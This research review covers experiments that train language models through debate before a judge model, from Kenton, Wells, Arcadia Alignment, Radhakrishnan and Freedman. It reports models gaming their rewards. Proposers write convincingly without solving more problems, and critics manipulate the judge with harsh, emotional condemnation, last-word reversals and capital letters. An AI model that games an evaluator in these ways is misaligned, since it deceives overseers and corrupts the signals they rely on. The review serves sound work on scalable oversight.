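Kenton and colleagues compared training with one explainer to training with two competing explainers on competition mathematics problems. They used the problems' known answers to measure progress, but not to reward the models in either setup. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at the start, but that model soon overtook it.

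In the baseline, *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), the model wrote a solution and the judge decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward $r$ was the fraction of times the judge decided that it was. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which commented on the solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was $1-r$.

The proposer chose its own answer, and the critic didn't have to defend a different one. Early in training the critic often agreed with the proposer, but by late in training it rarely did, whatever its instructions were, because agreeing lowered its reward. Even when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, the rewards in either training method brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak.

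To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of solutions that are right, $q$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $c$ is the share that are both right and accepted. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 72% and the MCC is 0.61. If the model then learns to write more convincingly without solving more problems, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The average reward would then rise to 96%, and the MCC would fall to 0.20.

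The baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the model's accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. The judge also became less thorough, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With the critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A model rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, and the researchers consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline.

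### When the critic exploits the judge

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment with less reassuring results. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in a longer one the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last.

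With this judge, the proposer became more accurate in both versions than when it was trained without a critic, but less accurate than when it was trained from the answer key. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Often it first agreed that a solution was correct, then called it wrong in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. These tactics also misled a stronger judge, but more slowly.

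Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. They ran each version only once and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline, so the evidence for the gain in accuracy is tentative.

The way the training calculates rewards may explain why the proposer improved while the judge got worse. The proposer made eight attempts at each problem, and the training subtracted their average reward from the reward for each attempt. The training signal therefore depends on how much more reward a right solution gets than a wrong one. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later only 30% and 10%. It now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so the training still favors right answers.

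This helps reconcile the two experiments. A proposer hacks the judge by getting it to accept wrong solutions, and a critic by getting it to reject right ones. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic reduced hacking by the proposer, whereas Wells and colleagues mostly saw hacking by the critic.

Kenton and colleagues had the same trouble until they restricted the critic. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects everything, right and wrong solutions get the same reward, so the proposer has nothing to learn from. They therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalized the critic for going over. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about ambiguous wording, though it also found steps that the proposer had skipped. The limit may also keep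 the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Their result therefore supports debate with a restricted critic, and they expect judge hacking to be the default without such restrictions.

The experiments also differed in difficulty. Kenton and colleagues argue that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in the other study, and that its designers therefore limited the model's reasoning artificially. Both studies let the critic speak last in at least one version, so speaking last can't be enough on its own to ruin the judge's verdicts.

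Kenton and colleagues compare a dishonest critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer, so a dishonest critic would do no harm if it made that answer better. This reasoning doesn't apply to a fact-checker that shows both explanations to its readers, because a model trained to make false accusations would make them to those readers.

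One possible remedy is to reward the critic for correct verdicts instead of rejections. Kenton and colleagues tried this, using the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for its own classification. It improved only slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, so in this setting convincing the judge was harder than recognizing the right answer. The method also requires an answer key, which a developer could use to train the proposer directly.

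Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these changes would fix the problem or only move it elsewhere. Designing the rewards carefully may not be enough either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover–estimator debate with rewards that closely followed the theory, and they still report misaligned incentives.

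### Does the critic need training?

For single verdicts, Elasky and colleagues got most of debate's benefit from one critique by an untrained model. Using an untrained critic during training would also take less compute, and the critic could not learn to manipulate the judge. The evidence on whether this would work is mixed. In preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, training against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

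*Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Arcadia Alignment simulated training without changing any model. For each of 28 problems, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution, then favoured the solutions that the judge rated highest. On programming and formal proofs, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy, as in reward hacking. Adding a critic reduced this effect, but selecting for the most damaging critiques as well made no measurable difference.

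The two results may differ because the proposer was optimized more strongly in one case than in the other. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks that the model already sometimes uses, whereas rewarding it over thousands of attempts can teach it new ones, including some that a fixed critic never catches. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a trained critic might become useful once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained one. Its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

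### Training the writers of independent explanations

In all these experiments, the critic reads the solution first. A few researchers have instead trained models with competing explanations, where neither writer has seen the other's text. Arnesen and colleagues used double consultancy only for evaluation. They had trained the consultants one at a time, as in the scheme with separate rewards.

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a direct test. A version of Claude 2 wrote arguments for both answers to questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. The debaters never saw each other's arguments, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Each argument earned the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer, which in the notation above is $a-b$ for one side and $b-a$ for the other.

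The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on correct answers, which probably caused the improvement, since more persuasive debaters didn't clearly make a given judge more accurate.

The one-turn debates by Arnesen and colleagues are still the better evidence that the reward itself matters, because the judge did better with competing debaters than with separately rewarded consultants in the same format.

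A comparison doesn't always protect the judge. Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two independent solutions to the same problem and rewarding the one it preferred. The model learned to hack the judge faster than in the baseline, probably because the two solutions were often equally correct. If a model solves 70% of problems on average, two attempts at the same problem are both right or both wrong at least 58% of the time. In those cases the judge has to choose by something other than correctness, such as presentation, and training reinforces that choice. Similarly, when Wells and colleagues let two debaters each propose an answer, the debaters often gave essentially the same solution and argued about superficial details.

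Explanations for opposite labels avoid this, because exactly one side is right on a clear true-or-false claim. But half of the training then consists of defending wrong answers, so it makes the model better at advocacy, not more truthful. To train for truthfulness, a developer could use the judge's verdicts to reward a separate model that answers "true" or "false". Those rewards would be only as accurate as the verdicts, so the new model might learn the judge's mistakes.

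When labelled claims are available, the writer can instead be rewarded for a correct verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, did this with a successor to their ArgLLMs that can also answer "uncertain". One model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the arguments for and against each claim, and a formula combined their scores into a verdict. Training the writer raised accuracy on 750 claims from 58.5% to only 59.1%. Training only the model that scores the arguments raised it to 67.7%, while asking Qwen3-8B directly gave 63.5%. On a second set of real-world claims, using the trained scorer was only about as accurate as asking directly.

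This reward gives the writer no reason to argue the wrong side well. The writer produces both sets of arguments and is rewarded whenever the verdict is right, so a weak case for the wrong answer helps it. That may be harmless while the labels are correct, but on new claims the writer would have to decide for itself which side to argue weakly.
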